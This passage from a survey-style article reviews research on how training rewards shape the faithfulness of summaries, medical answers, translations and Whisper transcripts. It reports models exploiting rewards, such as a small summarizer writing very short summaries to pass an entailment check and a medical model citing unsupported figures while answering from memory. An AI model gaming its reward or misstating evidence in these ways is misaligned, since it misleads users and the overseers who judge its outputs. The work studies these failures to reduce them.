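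Most of the gap must have another cause, plausibly a general pressure to be correct. Models also misreported harmless claims, such as a false result in calculus, and the gap for math and ordinary facts averaged 16.8 points across all 22 models. Raters usually prefer true answers to false ones, which is desirable when a user asks a question about the world. If a model trained on those preferences also favors true statements when summarizing, it will correct its sources, making its summaries factual but unfaithful.

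Zahraei and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for DPO's effect, proposing that its training pairs mark faithful summaries of objectionable sources as the rejected option. They did not count such pairs in the original data, but when they reran DPO on pairs in which the faithful summary was the chosen option, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This shows that DPO can also make a model more faithful to disbelieved sources, so its effect depends on which outputs the data favor.

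The models had almost no gap on claims the researchers classed as subjective, such as political positions and open scientific questions. The researchers conclude that the gap appears only when a model has a confident belief. However, one of these "subjective" claims is that the Armenian genocide is a disputed story exaggerated for political ends, which most chat models would presumably reject. A confident belief may therefore be necessary for the gap but not sufficient.

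### Whether the reward favors fluency

Two further tests by Zahraei and colleagues help separate fluency from these other causes. In the first, they used the reward model released by the Tulu-3 developers to score pairs of responses to each test document, one faithful and one unfaithful. They built both from fixed templates to keep length, style and fluency the same.

The reward model scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs about subjective claims but in only 78.6% of pairs about health, science and stereotypes. On false statements of ordinary fact, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth, it tended to score the unfaithful response higher. This reversal is consistent with the model rewarding true statements. Fluency can't explain it because both responses were equally fluent, and safety is an unlikely explanation because the claims are harmless.

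The researchers then replaced the templates with responses that models had actually written. On health, science and stereotypes, the reward model's preference for faithful responses disappeared, and the unfaithful ones scored slightly higher, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Zahraei and colleagues explain that many of the unfaithful responses were fluent, well-organized corrections, which the reward model scored highly for their quality. This is the experiments' most direct sign that good writing can offset a penalty for unfaithfulness. But the real responses also differed in content, so fluency may not explain the whole change. Also, DPO doesn't use a reward model, so this one is only a proxy for the preferences that DPO learned from.

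The second test tracked OLMo-3 7B through its training. The researchers had the finished model write 128 summaries of each document, and kept the documents for which it had written both faithful and unfaithful ones. They then used the version of the model from each stage to score the same summaries:

$$s_t(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\big[\log P_t(y\mid x) - \log P_t(y)\big].$$

Here x is the request with its document, y is a summary of |y| tokens, and P_t is the probability assigned by the version from stage t. The first term is high if the summary is probable given the document. The second is Lim and colleagues' measure of fluency, the summary's probability without any document, so subtracting it leaves only what the document adds. If an unfaithful summary's score rises relative to a faithful one's, the reason can't simply be that the model assigns it a higher probability as English text.

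At every stage, the model scored faithful summaries above unfaithful ones more than half the time. For documents about health, science and stereotypes, this preference dropped sharply at DPO and only partly recovered afterward. For other subjects, it hardly dropped at DPO and ended higher than before any of this training. On the sensitive subjects, DPO therefore weakened the source's influence on the model, beyond any change in what the model treated as natural English. The test covers only one model, which had the smallest gap of the four whose stages the researchers compared.

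### Rewards for correct answers only

In the last kind of training, a program compares the model's final answer with an answer key. The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so there is no rater whom good prose might mislead. But the reward also doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer, so it does little to encourage the model to use a source when it can answer from memory.

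*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) studied this in a model that answers medical exam questions. The model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, searches clinical guidelines and research abstracts, writes a short evidence summary with numbered citations, and then gives an answer. The researchers first trained it on 38,000 examples, filtered to remove those with wrong answers or poorly supported evidence, and then trained it further with one of two rewards. One reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and the other also required support from the cited sources.

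| | Imitation only | Reward for correct answers | Reward for correct and supported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Claims without support from a cited source | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |
| Points of accuracy lost with irrelevant search results | 8.4 | 5.2 | 16.6 |

Rewarding only the correctness of answers made the model more accurate but nearly doubled its rate of unsupported claims. A larger model with 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern, and its rate of unsupported claims rose from 15.2% to 30.5%.

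For the last row of the table, the researchers secretly replaced the search results with results for unrelated questions. The model trained only for correct answers lost just 5.2 points of accuracy, so it must have been answering largely from memory. The model also trained to support its claims lost three times as much.

In one example, the model trained only for correct answers recommended the right drugs for a diabetic patient with heart disease but misstated the evidence for one of them. It wrote, without a citation, that the drug had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial had found a 14% reduction in those events, and the 38% referred to deaths from cardiovascular causes. A doctor who relied on the explanation would greatly overestimate the benefit.

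The rate of unsupported claims includes true statements that the model failed to cite, so it is not a rate of false claims. GPT-5.5 judged whether each claim was supported. Two physicians checked 300 of its verdicts and agreed with 91%. The model trained only for correct answers also did much worse than the other model in the physicians' judgments.

GPT-5.5 also rated the outputs on five qualities, each out of 5. Training for correct answers alone raised internal consistency from 3.42 to 4.20 but lowered support from 3.25 to 2.82. The average of all five rose from 3.42 to 3.65, so a developer who watched only the average would have thought the explanations had improved. The reward never assessed the explanations, so they changed in this way without being rewarded for plausibility.

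The second reward works mainly through what Chen and colleagues call a gate, which gives credit for a correct answer only if every claim in the evidence summary cites a source that supports it, according to an entailment model. A separate bonus rewards stronger support. With the bonus but no gate, 12.8% of claims lacked support. Adding the gate reduced this to 4.7%, and accuracy was no lower than with the simpler reward. Correctness and support were therefore compatible in this task, but the simpler reward gave the model no incentive to provide it.

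Training a model with rewards for correct answers does not always make it less faithful. In the four models that Zahraei and colleagues followed, the final stage left faithfulness to sources the model agreed with almost unchanged. Faithfulness to sources it disbelieved improved by 3.1 points in Tulu-3 8B and 4.0 in OLMo-3 32B, and barely changed in the other two. The mixed leaderboard results for reasoning models, which get a lot of this training, also don't suggest a general decline.

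The difference may come from what the models practice during training. Chen and colleagues' model had sources to consult but could earn the reward without using them, so training strengthened its tendency to ignore them. A typical math problem contains everything needed to solve it, so training on math gives a model no comparable chance to learn to ignore a document.

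## Training experiments: automatic scores as the target

The reward for correct medical answers did not depend on the source, so an obvious remedy is to reward outputs for being faithful to the source. Researchers have built such rewards from automatic measures of faithfulness, which are much cheaper than human raters. In most of these experiments, the models fabricated less after training, and fluency hardly fell where it was measured, but the outputs usually became less detailed. Training also did little to reduce errors that the measure couldn't detect, and some models raised their scores by including very little information.

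### Entailment as the reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, started with an 11-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate BBC journalists' one-sentence introductions, which often contain facts missing from the rest of the article. They then trained it by reinforcement learning. A second model supplied the reward by estimating the probability that the article entails the summary. With the drift penalty included, a summary y of article x earns

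$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y) - \alpha\log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}.$$

A smaller α lets the model drift further from its starting point. For each of 100 articles, three raters answered yes-or-no questions about each system's summary and were told to answer "no" for even a slight fault.

| Summaries | Entailed, by the reward model | Supported, by raters | Covers what matters | Concise | Understandable |
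|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 99.0% |
| Imitation of entailed examples only | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 96.3% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 98.0% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 98.7% |
| Written by the journalists | not given | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% | 99.3% |

The share of supported summaries doubled under the weaker penalty. Using the same entailment model to remove bad training examples helped much less. Roit and colleagues give margins of error of about 5.6 points, calculated as if the three ratings of each summary were independent. The true margins are wider, but not wide enough to explain the doubling.

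Training didn't make the summaries harder to understand, but nearly every summary passed the test of understandability, so the test would not have detected slightly awkward prose. The model also didn't start copying sentences. The share of summary words that also appear in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but the copied runs still averaged only about one word.

The summaries got about 18% shorter. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries for which the entailment verdict flipped during training, usually from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as a time or place. In 13, it had made a detail vaguer, for example by saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Raters still found the shorter summaries better at covering what matters. But the reward would have been just as high if the model had dropped an important detail,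 such as the Mill Road bridge's unapproved funding.

### Errors outside the reward's reach

After training, the reward model accepted 94.7% of the summaries, while raters accepted only 56.6%. We can estimate which errors training removed if we assume that raters would reject every summary the reward model rejects. Before training, raters rejected 72.7% of summaries and the reward model rejected 36.1%, so 36.6% had errors that only the raters caught. After training, raters rejected 43.4% and the reward model rejected 5.3%, so that share was 38.1%. If the assumption is roughly right, training removed most of the errors that the reward model could detect and none of the others. The estimate is approximate because the raters saw only a sample of the articles that the reward model scored.

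The remaining errors are consistent with this. Roit and colleagues inspected 39 summaries that most raters had judged unsupported, and in 28 the error was a small addition, typically a name, number, place or role. One summary called a man an ambassador, which was true but not stated in the article. The reward model had accepted most of these additions, perhaps because it relied on facts learned in training.

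A small model, with 220 million parameters, exploited the reward more crudely by learning to write summaries half as long as the journalists', since a summary with fewer claims is easier to support. Models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters barely changed the length of their summaries under the same settings. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model assigns uninformative summaries a lower probability, which makes the drift penalty a better safeguard.

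Roit and colleagues also compared their method with Stiennon and colleagues' human-preference training, using the latter's released summaries of Reddit posts. The entailment model classified 99.4% of summaries as entailed by the source after entailment training, compared with 94.6% of the preference-trained summaries and 94.1% of those from Roit and colleagues' imitation-trained model. The first figure is inflated because the same entailment model provided the training reward. But a second measure, based on questions and answers, also scored entailment training highest and the other two about equally. Unlike Ye and colleagues' results, these figures show no sign that training on human preferences made summaries less faithful, even though the preference-trained summaries were a third longer. However, the comparison is between different base models, so it can't isolate the effect of the training.

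### Preference pairs without people

DPO needs pairs of chosen and rejected summaries, and a program can produce both. *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* describes a method that does this without scoring the summaries. The chosen summary comes from beam search, which keeps track of several likely wordings and returns the most probable one. The rejected summary comes from random sampling. Beam search is more faithful on average, so the researchers assume its summary is the better one in each pair.

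They tried this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with Reddit posts.

| Training | AlignScore | FactCC |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 89.2 | 64.2 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on human preferences | 83.1 | 54.4 |
| Imitation, then DPO on human preferences | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Imitation, then DPO on the model's own pairs | 91.6 | 72.1 |

Training on the model's own summary pairs produced better scores on both measures of faithfulness than training on human preferences. This is surprising, because the researchers sampled the rejected summaries so randomly that many must have been close to nonsense (their average AlignScore was 24.7). The model apparently became more faithful by learning to avoid text that no rater would have chosen.

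The new method showed little advantage in judgments of overall quality. GPT-3.5 preferred its summaries to those from human-preference DPO in 47% of comparisons. People split 51 to 49 in the evaluation described earlier, but they preferred the summary with the higher AlignScore on 69 of the 100 posts. When one summary scores much lower on AlignScore, people usually notice something wrong with it.

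The researchers acknowledge that their method may fall short on fluency. When they repeated the training for three rounds, each time using the latest model's summaries as the chosen ones, faithfulness scores rose as the summaries copied more and more text from the posts. One third-round summary was nearly identical to the post's title.

The method also fails when the two summaries are too similar. In one test, the researchers took the rejected summary from greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step and often produces nearly the same text as beam search. AlignScore fell to 52.0, and the output had almost no words in common with the reference summaries.

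Ye and colleagues argue that pairs of similar summaries are the most useful, if the labels are right. If two summaries differ only in a name or a number, the model can learn about the fact without also learning about style. But in any one pair, the beam-search summary may be the less faithful one. So they score both summaries with two measures that take little compute, SummaC and one that compares the meanings of sentences, and keep a pair only if both measures prefer the same summary. This discards 27% to 37% of pairs.

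The labels made a large difference. For BART on BBC articles, AlignScore was 61.9 before this training. DPO on pairs of beam search and greedy outputs lowered it to 36.3 when the beam search output was always labeled better, and raised it to 86.1 with Ye and colleagues' labels. They followed good practice by testing on different measures from the ones that supplied the labels, but AlignScore and SummaC both rest on entailment and may miss some of the same errors.

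As in Ye and colleagues' comparison with human-preference training, GPT-4o mini's judgments were less favorable to their method than the AlignScore results were. The table shows how much the method raised each model's AlignScore, and how often GPT-4o mini preferred the new summaries to those from the same model before this training.

| Model | BBC articles: gain | Preferred | Reddit posts: gain | Preferred |
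|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 24.7 | 51.4% | 9.3 | 47.2% |
| GPT-J | 16.1 | 44.2% | 4.2 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.6 | 42.0% | 2.1 | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 0.7 | 39.0% | 1.8 | 40.8% |

The judge preferred the version from before training for seven of the eight models. But models that gained more in faithfulness lost less in overall preference, and the order is the same in both collections. One explanation is that the judge does value faithfulness, but models that were already faithful lost detail and became only slightly more faithful. This is only a plausible reading, because there are just four models and they differ in many other ways.

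A third way to make pairs is to damage a good summary. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) swapped in false names and figures, then rewrote one or more sentences to include unsupported material. The damaged version became the rejected one. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes and scored faithfulness automatically from 0 to 1.

| Parameters | Before | After imitation | After DPO | Fluency before | Fluency after DPO |
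|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 3.92 | 3.91 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 4.45 | 4.44 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4.68 | 4.71 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 4.73 | 4.85 |

Fluency, as rated by a language model, didn't decline at any model size. DPO improved on imitation only in the two smaller models, perhaps because the larger ones already made few such crude errors. The smallest model was also less faithful when the rejected summaries combined false details with extensive rewriting (0.71) than when the rewriting was light (0.77). Lakara and colleagues warn that if the two summaries differ in style, the model may learn the style instead of the intended lesson, which supports Ye and colleagues' case for similar pairs.

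### Three scores instead of one

A reward for faithfulness alone doesn't train a model to include much of the source. In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) therefore scored summaries on three qualities. Faithfulness is the share of a summary's sentences that the source supports, completeness is the share of key facts that the summary covers, and conciseness is the share of the summary's sentences that convey a key fact.

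They collected 125,000 summaries that 13 models had written of documents ranging from news to meetings and medical papers, and had Llama 3 models score them. Then they used DPO to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on pairs of summaries with clearly different scores. Human annotators checked 70 summaries from each version of the model.

| Source of the training scores | Faithful | Complete | Concise |
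|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 90.2% | 63.6% | 78.4% |
| One overall grade, small judge | 86.8% | 66.9% | 82.6% |
| One overall grade, large judge | 94.7% | 67.5% | 84.0% |
| Three detailed scores, large judge | 98.0% | 69.7% | 95.9% |

When trained on three detailed scores, the model improved on every measure and beat the untrained 70-billion-parameter version, whose summaries were 95.3% faithful. When trained on a single grade from a weak judge, it wrote more complete and concise but less faithful summaries, as expected if the judge overlooks fabrications. The 3.4-point drop in faithfulness could be chance in such a small sample, but faithfulness also fell in an automatic test on 1,400 documents, from 86.4% to 83.6%.

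The same automatic test shows what happens when one quality is the only target.

| Target | Faithful | Complete | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Faithfulness | 94.2% | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| Completeness | 84.6% | 64.0% | 43.8% |
| Conciseness | 87.7% | 49.3% | 89.2% |
| Average of the three | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% |

Training for faithfulness alone barely reduced coverage here, and training for the average was nearly as good for faithfulness and also improved coverage. Completeness was the riskier target because a model that includes more has more chances to get something wrong.

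An average score can also hide a drop in faithfulness. When Song and colleagues replaced DPO with KTO, a method that learns from individual outputs labeled good or bad, the average of the three scores was 73.0%, against 73.5% for DPO. But only 80.9% of the KTO model's sentences were faithful, a smaller share than before training. Its much better conciseness score made up for this drop when the scores were averaged.

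DPO made the summaries more faithful without making the model copy more from the source. The model's score for new wording was 0.696 before training and 0.691 after. Training it to imitate the most faithful summaries lowered that score to 0.559 and still produced less faithful summaries than DPO did. Song and colleagues didn't score fluency because, they reasoned, language models already write fluently, so their experiment can't rule out a loss of fluency.

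### Hospital notes checked by clinicians

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* is especially useful because clinicians both counted errors and rated fluency. The task is to turn a doctor's account of a hospital stay into a plain-language summary for the patient. A detector marks suspicious phrases in a draft, and the model revises the draft to fix them. DPO then uses the revision as the chosen summary and the original as the rejected one.

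For Llama 3.1 8B, two clinicians marked errors in each summary without knowing which system had written it, and then settled their disagreements.

| Version | Unsupported statements | Contradictions | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21 | 8 | 4.05 | 3.23 |
| Imitation of clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 4.53 | 3.03 |
| DPO on revised drafts | 7 | 8 | 4.05 | 3.90 |

The extra errors after imitation were all unsupported statements, and invented medical procedures rose from 2 to 11, even as the summaries became more fluent. Like the BBC journalists, the clinicians who wrote the examples had used information that wasn't in the account given to the model.

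DPO removed two-thirds of the unsupported statements without making the output less fluent than the starting model's, but it did not reduce contradictions. The researchers report the best of the versions they tried, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

Fluency and faithfulness were not strictly opposed, though. When the model revised its drafts at the time of use, with no extra training, its summaries were as fluent as those from imitation and contained 22 errors instead of 57. Clinicians rated GPT-5, which had no special training, the most fluent of the systems they assessed, at 4.73, but it fabricated more than the untrained Llama model, with 36 errors compared with 29.

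### Rewarding a summary for being useful

A developer could reward a summary for helping someone complete a task instead of measuring its faithfulness. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) study this for a running summary, which a model rewrites as it reads each new part of a paper or conversation. Another model then has to work from the summary.

They argue in a lemma that such a reward leaves room for fabrication. Suppose someone needs to know only when the Mill Road bridge closes and what the closure depends on. A summary that gives both facts earns full marks, and it still does if it adds that engineers found cracks. More formally, split the summary into a useful part u and filler f, and let a be the answers that the reader needs. If the filler says nothing more about the answers once we know u, then

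$$H(a\mid u,f) = H(a\mid u),$$

where H is the remaining uncertainty. The filler doesn't change the reward, whether it is true or invented. The drift penalty keeps the model close to ordinary prose, so any leftover space is likely to fill with plausible text.

The reward therefore permits fabrication but may not encourage it, since a summary with no filler would score just as well. To discourage fabrication, Jeong and colleagues add a second reward, for grounding in the source. It measures how much more probable the source makes the summary, as does the score that Zahraei and colleagues used to follow OLMo-3 7B through its training. Here the source is the previous summary plus the latest text, and a separately trained model supplies the probabilities. Fluent but unsupported phrases earn little or no reward. Jeong and colleagues also considered measuring how well one could reconstruct the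 source from the summary, but rejected this because adding a false sentence to a good summary may not make the source any harder to reconstruct.

They tested the method with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 conversations and 338 scientific papers. GPT-4.1 broke each final summary into claims and checked them against the source. For the papers, another model also answered questions from the summary alone and lost a third of a point for each wrong answer.

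| Training | Conversations: false claims | Conversations: supported claims per summary | Papers: false claims | Papers: question score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 18.7 | 0.5% | 31.3% |
| Usefulness | 6.5% | 22.0 | 0.6% | 51.5% |
| Usefulness and grounding | 4.3% | 40.3 | 1.1% | 66.4% |

For conversations, the grounding reward cut false claims by a third while nearly doubling the number of supported ones, so the drop was not simply the result of fewer claims overall. For papers, it made summaries much more useful but slightly raised the rate of false claims.

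Rewarding usefulness without grounding did not increase fabrication much in papers, and it substantially reduced fabrication in conversations. The failure described in the lemma is possible but wasn't the main effect here. A false note about what a user wants often leads to a worse reply, so a reward for usefulness already penalizes some fabrications.

Five turns into a conversation, GPT-4.1 judged summaries from a model trained only on the final task more useful than untrained ones 82.1% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the full method. It judged them more truthful 70.5% of the time, compared with 78.6% for the full method. Jeong and colleagues attribute the first model's early lead in usefulness to speculation about the user. From the eighth turn on, the full method led on both measures.

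### When the score favors accuracy too much

In translation, training on an automatic score can cause the opposite problem, accurate translations that sound unnatural, because the standard measures favor accuracy over fluency. This seems to have happened to Unbabel in the 2024 competition.

The MetricX-24 figures given earlier imply that a system could lose 1.4 points of fluency to gain one point of adequacy and still score higher. But those figures describe existing translations, and a system trained on the measure might find other ways to raise its score. If the measure partly rewards literal wording, as CometKiwi may, the system could score higher just by following the source's word order.

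A separate reward for naturalness, like TranslateGemma's, instead pushes the system toward smoother prose. The greater its weight relative to the quality scores, the more accuracy the system can give up for smoothness and still increase its total reward.

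## Tools in use: transcripts, medical notes and summaries

Users of a finished tool can't retrain it with a different reward, but they can compare its output with the source. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for Whisper, a speech recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022. Whisper sometimes adds whole sentences that nobody said, usually where the recording contains little speech, and newer recognizers can do the same. Such comparisons can show how often a tool fabricates and what it makes up, but it is much harder to tell from them which part of the training is responsible.

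### How a recognizer writes without hearing

Whisper's encoder turns the audio into numbers that represent its sounds, and its decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, using those numbers and the text it has already written. As with translations, by Bayes' rule, the probability of a transcript y given the recording x depends on how well its words match the recording, P(x|y), and how probable they are as text, P(y).

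In a clear recording, the sound determines the transcript, because few sentences sound like "close the Mill Road bridge". In noise or silence, every sentence matches the sound about equally badly, so the transcript depends on P(y), the probability of the sentence before considering the audio, and the result is a fluent, ordinary sentence. A recognizer can also return an empty transcript, but it will favor one only if its training included enough audio without speech, paired with empty transcripts.

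Recognizers rely on expected wording even when the speech is clear. Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, silenced single words or short phrases in recordings and gave six recognizers both versions. For a word b that follows the words b_<, they measured

$$\log\frac{p(b\mid b_{<},\,x)}{p(b\mid b_{<},\,\tilde x)},$$

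where x is the original recording and x̃ the one with the silence. (For words of several tokens, they averaged over the tokens.) A value near zero means that the recognizer found the word about as probable without its sound.

Depending on the recognizer, 33% to 49% of correctly transcribed single words lost no more than half their probability. When the recognizers transcribed the edited recordings, they still wrote 69% to 96% of the words and phrases in this group, depending on the recognizer and the recordings, but only 3% to 17% of the others.

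This isn't fabrication, since the speaker did say those words in the original, and neighboring sounds may carry traces of a silenced one. Guessing from context helps when a cough or a bad phone line obscures a word. But a recognizer that can fill in an expected word missing from the audio may also write that word when the speaker said something less expected.

### Why the usual score hides fabrication

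Developers usually judge recognizers by word error rate, which compares the output with a trusted transcript:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

Word error rate is (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of substituted words, D the number deleted, I the number inserted and N the length of the trusted transcript. Suppose a recognizer transcribes a 1,000-word council meeting perfectly but adds the sentence "Engineers had found cracks in its supports." The seven extra words raise the error rate by 0.7 percentage points, as much as writing "a" for "the" seven times.

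Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) measured fabrication separately in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*. They ran 20 speech recognizers on recordings from law, medicine, aviation and other fields, and used GPT-4o mini to compare each output with the trusted transcript.

| Recognizer | Recordings | Word error rate | Outputs labeled as fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
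| Whisper large-v3 | Medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Supreme Court proceedings | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| wav2vec2 | Conversations | 43.4% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Conversations | 47.4% | 32.1% |

Whisper had nearly the same word error rate on the medical and legal recordings but fabricated text more than three times as often on the legal ones. It also fabricated text more often the less a recording resembled an audiobook.

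The last two rows show models with different designs. The version of wav2vec2 in this test has only an encoder and turns sounds into letters, while Qwen2-Audio is built on a language model. At similar word error rates, Qwen2-Audio fabricated five times as often. Atwany and colleagues found that encoder-only recognizers generally fabricated less relative to their other errors, which fits the idea that predicting text makes fabrication more likely. But a recognizer that makes many more errors overall can still fabricate more often. On audio deliberately distorted to fool recognizers, wav2vec2 had a word error rate of 100.1%, compared with 33.3% for Whisper large-v3. GPT-4o mini labeled 96.5% of wav2vec2's outputs as fabrication, compared with 49.8% of Whisper's.

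Some of those outputs may have been gibberish rather than convincing sentences. The labels are also rough. On a sample of very inaccurate transcripts, two people agreed 71% of the time, and GPT-4o mini agreed with a person 60% of the time.

### What Whisper added to interviews

The best-known audit is *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). It used interviews in which 437 people in the United States were asked to talk about their lives, retell fairy tales or describe pictures. Some of them had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of speech into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, 5,335 of them from speakers with aphasia, and ran every segment through Whisper twice in April and May 2023.

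At the time, Whisper's fabrications often changed from one run to the next. In one segment, a speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter." One run added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the other added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. Koenecke and colleagues therefore looked for segments where the transcripts from the two runs differed by several words and Whisper had written more than the speaker said, then checked those segments by hand.

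The researchers confirmed fabrications in 187 segments, or 1.4%. For some segments, only one of the two runs contained a fabrication, so 312 of about 26,000 transcripts were affected, or 1.2%. At that rate, transcribing an hour of similar speech, cut up in the same way, would produce about four fabrications. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed fabrications that were the same in both runs and the researchers did not count text in other languages.

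They judged that 38% of the 312 transcripts contained something potentially harmful:

- 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. After correctly transcribing a sentence about rescuing a father and a cat, Whisper added one about a "blood-soaked stroller".
- 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions.
- 8% sounded like a broadcaster or website. One transcript broke off in the middle of the Cinderella story and continued, "Thank you for watching!"

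These percentages don't measure the effects of the invented text. The recordings were research interviews, and Koenecke and colleagues did not trace any harm to a speaker. They argue, plausibly, that invented references to violence could damage someone's court case or job application, but the audit can't show how often this happens. The text around the additions was often highly accurate, so a reader would have little reason to doubt the additions.

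Whisper fabricated text in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from other speakers. The gap remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, education and background. They suspected that pauses explained the gap, because on average 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for other speakers.

Their statistical model only partly supports this explanation. It estimates that raising the silent share from 15% to 41% would increase the odds of a fabrication by about 28%, while the observed odds differed by about 42%. Among speakers with aphasia, the silent share was nearly the same in segments with fabrications (42.4%) as in those without (40.6%). Pauses seem to matter, but they don't reliably predict which segments will contain fabrications.

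In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments, and only 12 still produced fabrications. In the spring, about 83% of runs on these segments had produced them, so chance can't explain the drop. The researchers attribute it to updates to Whisper in November. They also reran 250 randomly chosen segments and found one new fabrication.

Koenecke and colleagues chose the 187 segments because Whisper failed on them. Competing services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI fabricated nothing on these segments, and the researchers concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. But another recognizer might fail on different segments, so a fairer comparison would have checked each service's output on all 13,140 segments for fabrications.

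### Recordings with no speech at all

When a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, so any words the recognizer produces are fabricated. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 such clips, including animal sounds, machinery, noise and silence. The model produced words for 40.3% of them.

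Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching," made up 35% of these outputs. Others were subtitle credits naming an online captioning community. Barański and colleagues trace such phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts. Captions often contain credits that nobody speaks, so a model trained on them learns to write words that aren't in the audio. The BBC journalists' introductions had a similar effect on summarizers.

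Clip length mattered more than the type of sound. When the researchers cut or joined the same sounds into clips of different lengths, Whisper wrote text for 52% of one-second clips, 12% of ten-second clips and 62% of thirty-second clips.

Other tests of the same model give very different rates. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports between 21% and 76% on three collections of everyday sounds. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 87%. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports 62% for silence if only words count as output, but 100% if a lone full stop counts too. The tests differ in their sounds, settings and definitions of an output, so a rate is hard to interpret without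 those details.

These rates also come from difficult material. Zolkepli searched several collections of recordings for clips in which a speech recognizer either wrote text where a detector found no speech or repeated itself at least six times. It did one or the other in 55% of clips from unedited YouTube audio, 2.9% from meetings, 0.4% from company conference calls and 0.01% from carefully read speech. The detector can make mistakes, but the range shows that the failure rate depends heavily on the type of recording.

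### Silence at the cost of omission

The simplest remedy is to remove the parts of a recording that contain no speech before transcribing it. Barański and colleagues added non-speech sounds to recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly, and found repetition loops or known stock phrases in 21% of the new transcripts. Running a good speech detector before transcription lowered that share to 0.2% and cut the word error rate from 105% to 8%.

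This doesn't solve the problem completely. *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks* transcribed neuropsychological tests with a version of Whisper that includes a speech detector. The transcripts still contained speech that Whisper had found in background chatter, and repetitions such as "the boy the boy the boy the boy," all of which had to be removed. An examiner testing someone's language could mistake such a repetition for a symptom.

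Suppressing a speech recognizer's fabrications can make it omit real speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suppressed a pattern of activity in Whisper's decoder that is linked to fabrication. Doing this for every recording cut fabrication on one set of sounds from 44% to 1.5%, but Whisper then rejected nearly 10% of real speech clips in a development test. When they did it only for recordings that Whisper had already flagged as possibly containing no speech, fabrication fell to 8.4% and the rejection rate was 1.9%.

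Zolkepli found a similar pattern in a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added audio without speech to its training data. This model wrote words for 17% of silent clips, compared with 62% for OpenAI's large-v3, and would have ranked first on a test that counted only fabrications. But when someone actually said one of Whisper's stock phrases, it recovered the phrase only 41% of the time, compared with 70% for large-v3.

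Zolkepli addressed this by training on both speechless clips with empty transcripts and synthetic recordings of the stock phrases with correct transcripts. In 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included the spoken phrases, including them reduced the text written for speechless audio in 31 pairs and improved recovery of real phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 83% of the phrases. On a harder set of speechless recordings, it still wrote words for 48%, down from nearly 100%.

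So speech recognizers can fabricate less without omitting more, at least when the starting point is the original Whisper. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) also reports cutting fabrication on audio with no speech by over 80% without making speech recognition less accurate.

### Losing the audio does not always produce fluent text

A speech recognizer that stops following the audio may produce gibberish instead of a believable sentence. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026), researchers deliberately disrupted two NVIDIA recognizers. One converts sounds to text without using the words it has already written, while the other has a small component that takes those words into account.

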